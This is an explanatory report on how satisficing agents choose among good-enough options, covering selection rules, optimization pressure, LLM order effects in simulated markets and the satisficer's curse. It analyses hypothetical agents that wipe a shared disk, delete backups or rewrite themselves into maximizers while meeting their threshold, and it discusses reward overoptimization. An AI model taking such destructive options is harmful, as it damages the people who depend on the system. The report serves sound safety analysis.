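# How a satisficing agent chooses among options that are good enough

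## What a threshold leaves undecided

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The word combines "satisfying" and "sufficing". Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, first put the idea forward in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), as Brown (2004) recounts in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*. Simon was arguing against an economics that treated administrative choice as maximizing. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists later took up the idea. In AI safety, satisficing is appealing because it might make agents more restrained. A maximizer always takes the option with the highest value, so it has a reason to choose an extreme option that scores even slightly higher than the others. A satisficing agent doesn't have that reason, but it may have no reason to avoid the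 extreme option either.

Some notation makes the gap visible. Let C be the set of options, where an option is anything the agent could choose: an action, a plan, a policy or a written answer. Let u(x) be the value of option x, and let t be the threshold, the lowest value at which an option counts as good enough. The acceptable set contains every option that reaches the threshold:

S = {x in C : u(x) ≥ t}

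A satisficing agent chooses from S, the set of acceptable options. If S has exactly one member, the threshold determines the choice. If S is empty, the agent has to search further, lower the threshold or give up. If S has several members, the definition of satisficing doesn't specify which one to choose, so the agent needs a selection rule to pick one.

Describing a satisficer as a maximizer of a coarser function does not determine which acceptable option it chooses. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), which formalizes Simon's ideas in the proof language Lean, represents the threshold as a function worth 1 above a reference point and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximizes this function will always take an acceptable option if it can find one. But all acceptable options have a value of 1, so the agent still needs a way to break the tie.

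### Simon's sequential search

The classical account of rational choice requires the chooser to attach a payoff to every possible outcome and rank the payoffs. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people do this in situations of any complexity, and proposed a simpler procedure. Each payoff is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, depending on whether it meets a threshold that Simon calls the "aspiration level". The chooser looks for an alternative whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

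Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The obvious objection is that offers of $16,000 and $25,000 are both satisfactory, yet any sensible seller prefers the second. Simon's first answer was that the seller may never face the two together, because offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Simon admitted that the two-valued procedure doesn't guarantee that a satisfactory alternative exists, or that there is only one. For the second problem, he added the rule that a chooser who examines alternatives in sequence selects the first satisfactory one. Simon's 1953 draft for the RAND Corporation, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, applied the rule "in any case". The published version confines it to sequential search, which is better because "first" means nothing without an order. In the house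 example, the market provides the order. In chess, it depends on the player's own thinking. A player who finds a forced mate usually plays it without checking for another. If there are several, Simon thought it very hard to predict which one the player would choose, because he had "no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined".

Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, concluded that satisficing is fundamentally a stopping rule. A satisficer in a cafeteria line takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. An optimizer walks to the end of the line, or stops when further looking is no longer worth the trouble. The two may choose the same meal, but they stop for different reasons and need different information to do so. When an agent already has a full list of ranked options, there is no search to stop, and Schmidtz found it hard to see the point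 of taking anything but the best.

Philosophers have mostly left the choice among acceptable options open on purpose. Tenenbaum, in *Acting and satisficing*, notes that most plausible satisficing rules permit the agent to take any option above the threshold but don't require a particular one. (Philip Pettit's version is an exception, since it requires the agent to take roughly the first such option.) Such a permission is enough for a theory of when a choice is rational, but someone building the agent needs more, because a program must return one particular option. Tenenbaum also shows that the permission looks odd when options appear side by side. Settling for $150,000 may be reasonable if holding out means months of worry, but if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, taking the lower one is plainly irrational, other things equal.

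In the appendix to Simon's 1955 article, a house seller who receives several offers on the same day accepts the highest of those above the acceptance price. This is sensible and harmless when selling a house. But if an AI agent generates a whole batch of plans and compares them this way, the threshold doesn't affect which plan it chooses whenever at least one passes, because the best acceptable plan is also the best in the batch. An agent that chooses among acceptable options by value is therefore a maximizer over the options it has considered.

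Simon also narrowed the field by having choosers raise their aspiration level when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and lower it when they are hard to find. Over a series of choices, the satisfactory alternatives become nearly unique. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) simulates managers who adjust their aspiration levels this way and can also change how many alternatives they examine before stopping. As the managers' decisions became more interdependent, their aspiration levels began to oscillate, sometimes falling below zero. The direction of the adjustment matters more here than its stability, because a rising threshold removes the lowest-valued acceptable options first and the maximizer's choice last.

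### Armstrong's paperclip button

In "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 March 2015, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discussed the lack of a rule for how artificial agents choose among options that are good enough. Armstrong objected that nobody has specified what "minimum required" means, though people tend to picture a satisficer as an agent that does the minimum required to reach its goal.

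The example is an agent whose utility grows with the square of the number of paperclips it makes, with some bizarre bonuses at astronomically large numbers. Its threshold is an expected utility of 0.5, and in one minute it will be able to meet that threshold by pressing a button that makes a single paperclip. The agent can simply wait and press the button. It can also spend the minute rewriting itself into a maximizer of its own utility function, or of almost any other, provided that the button still gets pressed. Before pressing the button, it can send out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, or write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction and have strangers on the internet suggest creative ways of pressing buttons. All of these plans reach 0.5, so they satisfy the criterion equally well. Armstrong concluded that a designer who wants minimal impact, or any other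 form of restraint, has to build it in deliberately.

Two reasonable objections to the cream cheese example rely on something other than the threshold. The first, that no real agent would come up with the plan, relies on the proposer, which generates the candidate options and so determines which ones the agent considers and in what order. The second, that an agent with other things to do would press the button and move on, relies on a secondary criterion, a further quantity such as effort that ranks the acceptable options. Either the proposer or the secondary criterion may work well in practice. The example shows what a satisficer may do, but how often an actual system would do it depends on the selection rule.

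### Four selection rules

Four rules cover most of what designers have proposed or built:

- **First found.** The agent takes the first acceptable option that the proposer produces.
- **Random.** The agent draws an option by chance from the acceptable set, either with equal probabilities or with probabilities that follow some model of ordinary behaviour.
- **Least effort.** The agent takes the acceptable option that costs it the least time, computation or number of steps.
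- **Least impact.** The agent takes the acceptable option with the lowest score on an impact measure, a number meant to capture how much an option changes the world beyond its task.

Formal models of satisficing need a rule for choosing among options that meet the threshold, and different authors call different rules "satisficing". In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) define a satisficer that chooses uniformly at random among the options at or above the threshold. UCL, a learning algorithm by Reverdy and colleagues, is closer to Simon's account and stops exploring once its chosen action meets the threshold with high enough probability.

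*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyses an algorithm with a less obvious rule for choosing among acceptable actions. The agent faces a bandit problem, in which it repeatedly picks one of several actions with unknown average rewards. It scores each action as ρ × (r − t), where ρ is the share of past trials spent on that action, r is its average reward so far and t is the threshold, and then takes the action with the highest score. If t is 0.5, an action with average reward 0.6 and 80% of the trials scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while an action with average reward 0.8 and 20% of the trials scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Both are acceptable, but the agent stays with the more familiar one even though the other has the higher average reward. The agent is choosing by habit here, which a reviewer would not know from reading only the word "satisficing" in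 the documentation.

### The running example

This example compares the rules. An agent has to free at least 100 GB on a shared server and has seven options. An option's value is the number of gigabytes it frees, so t = 100. The numbers are invented.

| Option | GB freed | Commands needed | Files deleted | True harm | Base probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Clear old build files | 110 | 30 | 150 | 0 | 0.35 |
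| B. Delete old logs | 105 | 12 | 90 | 1 | 0.25 |
| C. Delete the shared backups | 400 | 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| D. Move a colleague's archive to an unreliable disk | 150 | 8 | 0 | 60 | 0.015 |
| E. Ask owners and delete what they release | 120 | 50 | 200 | 0 | 0.15 |
| F. Wipe the disk | 900 | 2 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| G. Delete own duplicates | 80 | 5 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |

The number of commands stands for effort, and the number of files deleted is the impact measure. True harm is the damage to the people who use the server, on an arbitrary scale, and the agent does not see this column. The base probabilities form the base distribution, the probability of each option before the agent applies the threshold. Here they represent how often people given this job would choose each option. (The letter C in the table names one option, while C in the notation above is the whole set.)

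Option G frees only 80 GB and fails the threshold. The other six pass, so the acceptable set is {A, B, C, D, E, F}. A maximizer picks F, which wipes the disk. The threshold removes the reason to pick F, but F stays in the acceptable set and counts as exactly as good as clearing old build files. A satisficing agent can therefore cause harm anywhere between 0 and 1,000 without violating its specification.

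Raising the threshold makes matters worse. Above 120 GB, only C, D and F remain, and they are the most harmful options in the table. Above 400 GB, only F is left. Shinriki and colleagues use the same effect in their bandit problems. They define an "optimal" threshold halfway between the best and second-best expected rewards, so only the best action can pass and satisficing becomes equivalent to optimizing. On the server, that threshold would be 650 GB. A high threshold is therefore a poor substitute for a selection rule, at least where the options with the highest values are also the dangerous ones.

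### Optimization pressure

To compare selection rules it helps to have a number for how far each one pulls the agent away from ordinary behaviour. Optimization pressure is that number. Let b(x) be the base probability of option x and p(x) the probability that the agent chooses it. The pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, with the logarithm taken to base 2 so that the result comes out in bits:

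D(p‖b) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / b(x)]

For example, an agent that always takes an option which people take one time in eight exerts log₂ 8 = 3 bits of pressure.

The formula is standard in machine learning. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) uses it, summed over a model's vocabulary, to compare a policy with the behaviour policy that generates its training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers track the KL distance between a language model in training and the model they started from, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug. The meaning of "optimization pressure" is less settled. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), it is a parameter that the designer adjusts, and lowering it keeps the agent's choices near a base distribution. In this report, it means the resulting distance from the base distribution.

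On the server, the maximizer always picks F and exerts log₂(1/0.005) = 7.64 bits. An agent that picks only acceptable options must avoid G. The acceptable options have a combined base probability of 0.80, so this agent exerts at least log₂(1/0.80) = 0.32 bits. The same threshold allows any amount between 0.32 and 7.64 bits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar, older measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which counts the bits of improbability in reaching an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* works through an example with eight equally likely outcomes, in which the second-best is worth log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. Yudkowsky's measure depends on how the agent ranks outcomes, whereas KL divergence measures any departure from the base distribution, whether towards better or worse outcomes. An agent that always chose G, the least valuable option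 on the server, would score 0 bits on Yudkowsky's measure and 2.32 bits on KL divergence. KL divergence is more useful to a reviewer who wants to know how unusual an agent's conduct has become.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared two ways of optimizing a language model against a learned score: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL distance, both to improve the model and to over-optimize it, and the paper concluded that KL distance is an inadequate measure of how much optimization has occurred. Two methods that use the same KL distance, measured in bits, may therefore not be equally dangerous.

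A small departure from ordinary behaviour also doesn't guarantee a small loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses an exact model with a handful of outputs, where ordinary behaviour earns a true reward of 0.3085. With a badly chosen score, even a tightly bounded method of steering the system reduced the true reward to about 0.042, because a harmful output with a high score lay close to ordinary behaviour. In the milder server example, the smaller departure also does more harm, since an agent that always deletes the shared backups exerts 5.06 bits and does 100 units of harm, while one that always moves the colleague's archive exerts 6.06 bits and does 60.

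## Taking the first option that passes

The simplest selection rule is a loop. The proposer produces an option and the agent evaluates it. If the value reaches the threshold, the agent stops and acts. Otherwise, the proposer produces another option. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) gives this as the standard definition of satisficing for agents that learn from rewards. A working version also needs a limit on the number of proposals, since the loop would run forever if no acceptable option existed.

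The main argument for the rule is that it takes little work. The agent doesn't need to list or rank all the options, and it only has to keep one candidate in memory at a time. If the first proposal passes, the agent has done a single evaluation, however many options exist. An optimizer that searches only as long as searching is worth the effort has to forecast what it would find next. Wall cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that this can take more time, knowledge and computation than the unlimited rationality it replaces.

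All of this requires the agent to examine options one at a time. To compare with their own algorithm, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi turn the standard definition into a program that tries actions at random while every average reward is below the threshold. As soon as one is above it, the program takes the action with the highest average. Choosing the highest is harmless in their setting because the agent stops trying other actions once one passes, so it never has a second passing action to compare. Given a batch of finished plans, the same step would pick the best one, as Simon's house seller does with several offers on the same day.

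### How the order settles the choice

A comment on the LessWrong post *Defining a limited satisficer* describes a satisficer by its value function, its threshold and the order in which it considers solutions. Anyone who knows all three can work out exactly which solution it will pick, which is impossible without knowing the order.

On the server, four plausible sequences lead to four different choices:

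| Order of proposals | Proposals needed | Option taken | True harm | Pressure (bits) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Most common practice first | 1 | A. Clear old build files | 0 | 1.51 |
| Least space freed first | 2 | B. Delete old logs | 1 | 2.00 |
| Fewest commands first | 1 | C. Delete the shared backups | 100 | 5.06 |
| Most space freed first | 1 | F. Wipe the disk | 1,000 | 7.64 |

Every row uses the same agent, value function and threshold. In the second row, the agent needs two proposals because option G comes first and frees only 80 GB. In the last row, the agent picks the same option a maximizer would, after evaluating only that option.

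A programmer can easily make an agent try short commands first, since they are quick to generate and test. This least-effort rule goes wrong on the server because deleting everything in a directory takes one command, while deleting only the files nobody needs takes thirty.

The LessWrong commenter wanted a "well-behaved" satisficer to consider solutions in rising order of effort and side effects combined. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider the curtains very early, a satellite that blocks the sun much later, and a mission to destroy the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get there. The drastic solutions in this example are also laborious. In software they often aren't, so a designer who sorts by effort alone gets the result in the third row of the table.

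### Proposals drawn at random

Many proposers don't generate options in a fixed order. A language model, for instance, will suggest different plans on different runs. The simplest way to model this is to treat each proposal as an independent draw from a distribution P, where P(x) is the probability of proposing option x and P(S) is the total probability of the acceptable set S.

For the agent to accept x on the k-th draw, the first k − 1 draws must all fail and the k-th must be x. The probability of that is

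(1 − P(S))^(k−1) × P(x)

Adding this up over every k gives a geometric series, and the sum is

p(x) = P(x) / P(S) for x in S, and 0 otherwise.

The agent chooses according to the proposer's distribution, with the failing options removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. The options that pass keep their relative odds. Each proposal passes with probability P(S), so the agent needs 1/P(S) proposals on average.

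The pressure relative to the proposer follows directly. For every acceptable option, p(x)/P(x) equals 1/P(S), so the logarithm is the same in every term of the sum and the divergence is exactly

D(p‖P) = log₂(1/P(S))

Suppose the proposer on the server draws from the base distribution. Then P(S) = 0.80, the agent needs 1.25 proposals on average, and the pressure is 0.32 bits, the minimum for any agent that takes only acceptable options. The choice probabilities become:

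| Option | Base probability | Probability of choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 0.35 | 0.4375 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.0375 |
| D | 0.015 | 0.01875 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.1875 |
| F | 0.005 | 0.00625 |
| G | 0.20 | 0 |

The agent wipes the disk once in 160 runs. People would do so once in 200. Average harm rises from 9.15 to 11.44, which is a factor of 1.25, the same as the average number of proposals. In general, no option becomes more than 1/P(S) times as likely as it was in the proposer's distribution, so average harm can't rise by more than that factor either. (Quantilizers, which draw from the top fraction of a base distribution, rely on a similar bound.)

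The guarantee weakens as the threshold rises. If the agent has to free 400 GB, only C and F pass, and P(S) falls to 0.035. The agent then goes through about 29 proposals on average and exerts 4.84 bits of pressure. It deletes the backups with probability 6/7 and wipes the disk with probability 1/7. A reviewer can anticipate this from the logs, because the pressure that the threshold adds is the base-2 logarithm of the average number of proposals per accepted option. If an agent that used to accept its first or second proposal now needs thirty, the threshold is adding much more pressure than before.

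### The proposer as the optimizer

The logs only show what the threshold adds. If P differs from the base distribution b, the agent's total pressure relative to ordinary behaviour has two parts:

D(p‖b) = log₂(1/P(S)) + Σ p(x) log₂ [P(x) / b(x)]

The first part comes from rejecting proposals that fail. The second part comes from the proposer, and the threshold does not limit it. For example, a proposer might suggest wiping the disk 60% of the time, deleting the backups 30% of the time and clearing build files the remaining 10%. All of its proposals pass, so the first part is zero, and in the logs the agent appears to succeed on its first attempt every time. The second part is 4.96 bits, and the average harm is 630.

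**A fixed list** is the easiest proposer to check, because someone can read it. If the list runs A, B, E, C, D, F, the agent will clear old build files whenever that frees 100 GB. But if someone has already cleared the build files and the logs, and the owners have nothing to release, the agent will go on to delete the shared backups. A reviewer therefore has to check what the agent will do when the first few entries fail. It is often better to end the list early and have the agent report that it found nothing acceptable.

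**A sampler of ordinary behaviour** is the case worked out above. Its weakness is that calling the behaviour "ordinary" assumes something about how the sampler was made. A language model trained only to predict human text approximates what people write reasonably well, though what people write about servers differs somewhat from what they do to them. Once a developer trains the model further to earn high scores, it no longer samples ordinary behaviour, even if it still draws its answers at random. The formula for p(x) still holds, but P has changed.

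**A search or trained model that ranks by value** may propose the maximizer's choice first. Another commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* considered several ways to build a satisficer and found that nearly all of them run an optimization algorithm with a different stopping condition, so they may inherit optimizers' drawbacks. How bad this is depends on the size of the search steps. Wall describes local search, which changes one or a few features of the current solution at a time. A local search that improves the plan gradually will usually stop a little above the threshold, near option B. Steepest-ascent search compares several alternatives and moves to the one with the largest improvement. If wiping the disk, the highest-value option, is among them, the search moves there in one step and stops because the threshold is met.

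This last proposer is the one to worry about in capable systems, because developers train models to produce good answers early. When a model is very good at a task, its first answer usually passes, so the threshold has little effect. Whether the agent is restrained then depends almost entirely on what its training rewarded. A loop that retries a language model until a check passes has the same structure, with the model as the proposer.

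### First offers in a simulated market

There is some evidence that language-model agents follow the first-found rule even when their instructions tell them to look for the best deal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft Research, in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The market had two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music or outdoor seating. A purchase counted only if it included all of them, and the customer's gain was then a fixed value, twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. The buying agents could search, send messages, receive offers and pay, and their instructions were to meet every requirement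 at the lowest price.

Bansal and colleagues tested two kinds of order separately. For the order of search results, they listed three identical businesses and varied only their positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose all three positions about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the last position most often, for 57.1% of its restaurant choices and 66.7% of its contractor choices.

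The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect. The first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* post on the study gives these shares:

| Buying agent | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
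| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents don't really compare offers and are "satisficing with the first acceptable offer". The researchers report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, which is too high for the least affected case, GPT-4.1 buying from contractors. There, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third won 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5.

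The direction of the effect is convincing, but the exact shares are less reliable. All the percentages in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, so each row may be based on as few as 15 purchases. The environment may also encourage the behaviour, because offers arrive at different times and an agent has to fetch more messages to compare them when it could already pay. Still, real marketplaces and inboxes work this way too.

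Accepting early also works worse when the list of candidates is long. When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, total customer gains fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents that contact more unsuitable businesses also receive more poor offers early and accept one of them. The derivation above includes a weaker version of this problem, because the quality of the option a first-found agent accepts depends on the mix of options it sees. The simulated agents did worse than the formula predicts because they sometimes paid for offers that didn't meet the customer's requirements at all.

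### Order effects in later experiments

Later experiments mostly show the agent all its options at once, so they can measure whether it favours a position in a list, but not whether it would pass up a good enough option to wait for another. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) has 28 models choose between hotels in 3,600 tasks built from 179 real New York properties, and repeats each task with the order swapped. Five small open models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, picked the option listed earlier 88% to 100% of the time, regardless of what the hotels were like. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to the hotels themselves, though some leaned towards earlier or later positions. This suggests that models become less likely to choose by position alone as they improve.

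Order matters more when little else separates the options. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had GPT-4o recommend one of two closely matched products and found that it chose the first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. When the sales message on one of the products had little influence, the figure rose to about 65%. They also measured the value of the first position by raising the first product's price until the model stopped preferring it. For models that pay attention to price, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price. It was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two models that barely react to price. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which looks at how models choose between software tools, reports a stronger effect. Given two neutral descriptions, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek picked the first tool in 80% to 97% of trials. Claude favoured the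 second tool and picked the first in only 21%.

The influence of order is a problem for a satisficing agent. A shopping agent that cares about price has a reason to ignore position as soon as prices differ. A satisficing threshold deliberately removes such reasons by treating all acceptable options as tied, and order has the most influence when options are tied.

### What to inspect in a proposer

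A reviewer should start with the training objective. If a developer trained the proposer to predict what people do, its early proposals will tend to be ordinary. If the developer trained it to maximize the same value that the threshold checks, its early proposals will tend to be extreme, and a high acceptance rate isn't reassuring. To test this, the reviewer can switch off the stopping rule, collect a hundred proposals for the same task, and see where the first one ranks by value. Over many tasks, if the proposer isn't biased toward high-value options, its first proposal should rank near the top only as often as it would by chance. If the first proposal is nearly always among the best few, the agent is close to a maximizer.

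The sort order is easier to overlook, because it often comes from a tool that people don't think of as part of the agent. Someone short of disk space will usually list the directories by size, largest first. If an agent does the same and considers deleting each directory in turn, the first one it considers may well be the shared backups. When an agent works from the top through the output of a search engine, a database query or a file listing, the source of that output is part of the proposer.

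The most direct way to find such effects is to shuffle the candidates and run the agent again. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did this with shopping agents. They placed eight products in two rows of four and generated 500 random arrangements for each product category, also varying prices, ratings and labels. Other things equal, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as one directly below it. All three models they tested favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. So the first item on the page isn't necessarily the first one a model seriously considers, and putting the safest option at the top left may not have the effect a designer intends.

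Allouah and colleagues also found that telling the agent to ignore position made no significant difference, and that the position effect persisted when they replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of data. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top, so the results of a shuffle test apply only to the model version tested.

Finally, the designer needs to know who else can influence the order of the options. In the simulated market, a business could win by answering faster, without improving its food or lowering its prices. In Kireyev's hotel tasks, a booking site could steer the five position-bound models almost completely by rearranging its list. On a server, anyone who can name a directory or write a help page might be able to get an option in front of the agent early. The designer can remove this influence by collecting proposals until a deadline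 and then choosing among the acceptable ones at random. Choosing the best of them would also remove the advantage of speed, but the agent would then be maximizing again, over the batch.

### Whether passing options are equally good

When the acceptable options are identical, their order makes no difference to the person choosing, just as a shopper doesn't mind which of two identical cans they take. The objection that order shouldn't matter if every acceptable option is good enough is right in this case. In the test with three identical restaurants, a customer lost nothing when the agent always picked the same position, though this was arguably unfair to the other two owners.

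Options that pass usually still differ in the value the agent measures, and they can differ in anything it doesn't measure. One of Kireyev's tasks offers two hotels in midtown Manhattan. Both have a standard king room, free cancellation and a guest score of at least 8 out of 10, but one costs $148 a night and the other $281. If a traveller asked for those three features but forgot to mention a budget, both hotels would pass, and whether the traveller paid the extra $133 a night would depend on which hotel the agent checked first.

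A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* pointed out that an agent that only wants ten paperclips might make them in a way that also kills everyone, if that plan "showed up first in its search algorithm". This could happen where disturbing the outside world takes little extra effort. The commenter said people tend to assume it takes more, so that an agent with a modest goal will leave the world alone. Another comment made the point geometrically. If someone flattens a ten-dimensional shape onto a two-dimensional sheet and cares only about its shadow, there is a lot of room to move in the other eight dimensions without changing the shadow. Accepting anything close to the best shadow leaves even more room.

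Measuring more is the natural fix, but the agent on the server can't check how much harm an option does, because it doesn't see the harm column. If it could reject options that do more than 1 unit of harm, the acceptable set would shrink to A, B and E. The order of the options would then decide only between a harm of 0 and a harm of 1, and the objection would be nearly right. The agent's designer can add rules against the harms they think of in advance, such as a ban on touching backups. That would rule out C and F but still let the agent move a colleague's archive to an unreliable disk.

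## Checking the threshold when values are only estimated

So far the agent has known exactly what each option is worth. A real agent usually has only an estimate, such as a forecast of how much space a command will free or a learned score for a written answer. If u(x) is the true value of option x and e(x) is the error, the agent sees

û(x) = u(x) + e(x)

and accepts x when û(x) ≥ t. Even if the errors average zero over all options, they don't average zero over the options that pass.

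Option G on the server frees 80 GB when the agent needs 100, so it passes only if the agent overestimates it by at least 20 GB. Option B frees 105 GB and fails if the agent underestimates it by more than 5 GB. In both cases the agent rejects the option when the error is too low and accepts it when the error is high enough, so accepted options are worth less, on average, than the agent estimated.

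### The satisficer's curse

The economist Robert Marks named this effect in *The Satisficer's Curse* (2013). It is the systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. Marks treats it as the most general of three related curses. The winner's curse requires an auction, in which the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the item most. The optimizer's curse requires several options, from which someone chooses the one with the highest estimate. The satisficer's curse can arise with a single option and no competition.

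Suppose the true values of the options follow a standard normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors follow the same distribution, independently of the values. The estimates then have a standard deviation of σ = √2, and the average estimate among options that pass is

E[û | û ≥ t] = σ φ(t/σ) / [1 − Φ(t/σ)]

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. For a threshold of 2, this comes to 1.414 × 0.1468 / 0.0786 = 2.64. Since values and errors have the same spread, each makes up half of the estimate on average. The accepted options look like 2.64 and are really worth 1.32, which is below the threshold. Only 18% of them are truly worth 2 or more.

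| Threshold | Options that pass | Average estimate | Average true value | Accepted options that truly reach the threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 1 | 24% | 1.83 | 0.92 | 45% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 2.64 | 1.32 | 18% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 3.51 | 1.75 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.23% | 4.42 | 2.21 | 0.8% |

As the threshold rises from 0 to 4, the average overestimate grows from 0.56 to 2.21. The accepted options get better, but they fall further short of the threshold.

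### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, had described the corresponding effect for someone who always takes the option with the highest estimate. Such a person should expect disappointment even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

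Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. Let i be that option and j the option that is truly best. The estimate for i is at least as high as the estimate for j, and the true value of i is at most that of j. The overestimate for i is therefore at least as large as the overestimate for j. The overestimate for j averages zero, because the true values alone determine which option is j, so the overestimate for i can't average less than zero.

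The expected disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more, because the chooser is then more likely to pick the best one. Smith and Winkler's original figures overstated this decrease, and they published a correction in 2007. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first published. The figure of 0.85 for equal options did not change.

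In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that an optimizer overestimates what its decisions will yield, but the decisions themselves aren't necessarily bad. If every estimate is equally noisy, correcting for the bias lowers the high estimates without changing their order, so a maximizer would still pick the same option. But the bias can change what a satisficing agent accepts, because the agent compares each estimate with a fixed threshold, and an option whose true value is below the threshold can have an estimate above it. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct the results of experiments, similarly distinguishes finding the best option from estimating what the chosen one is worth, and finds that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants.

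Shared errors also affect the two curses differently. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser takes it. If the errors always match, that falls to 50% and the average disappointment disappears. Shared errors don't remove the disappointment when the agent uses a threshold. If a wrong assumption raises every estimate on the server by 20 GB, the ranking stays the same but option G now passes. If it lowers every estimate instead, the agent may find nothing acceptable and do nothing, in which case the low errors don't offset the high ones.

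### How the selection rule changes the error

In the standard normal example with a threshold of 2, an agent that picks a passing option at random overestimates its value by 1.32 on average, and all of that error comes from the threshold. An agent that takes the first passing option from a series of independent random proposals overestimates by the same amount, because it accepts passing options in the same proportions.

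If the agent examines 100 options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that estimate averages 3.55, but the option's true value averages 1.77. Taking the highest adds about 0.45 to the overestimate. An option whose estimate is exactly 2 is worth 1 on average, so a local search that stops just above the threshold makes a smaller error but also gets a worse option. Judged by value alone, taking the highest estimate is the best of the three choices. Arguments against it have to rely on harm that the estimate leaves out or on errors that don't follow the pattern assumed here.

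On the server, noisy estimates increase harm even when the agent doesn't rank the options. Suppose the agent draws proposals from the base distribution, makes a fresh estimate each time with a standard deviation of 20 GB, and takes the first option whose estimate reaches 100 GB. Clearing old build files frees 110 GB, but is estimated at less than 100 GB 31% of the time. Wiping the disk frees 900 GB, so its estimate practically never falls below the threshold. The agent wipes the disk once in 120 runs, up from once in 160 with exact values, and average harm rises from 11.4 to 15.1. It also chooses G in 5.3% of runs.

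### When a higher threshold stops helping

In the normal example, a stricter threshold always selected better options. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on the shape of the errors. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They study the average true value of accepted options as the threshold rises without limit, which they note could describe a satisficing agent that takes random acceptable actions.

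As the agent raises its threshold, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit if the true values have no upper limit, the errors are independent of them, and extreme errors are rare enough, as with a normal distribution. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not so rare, and the true values have much lighter tails, that average falls back to the average of all options. The agent then rejects nearly every option but does no better on average than if it had picked one at random.

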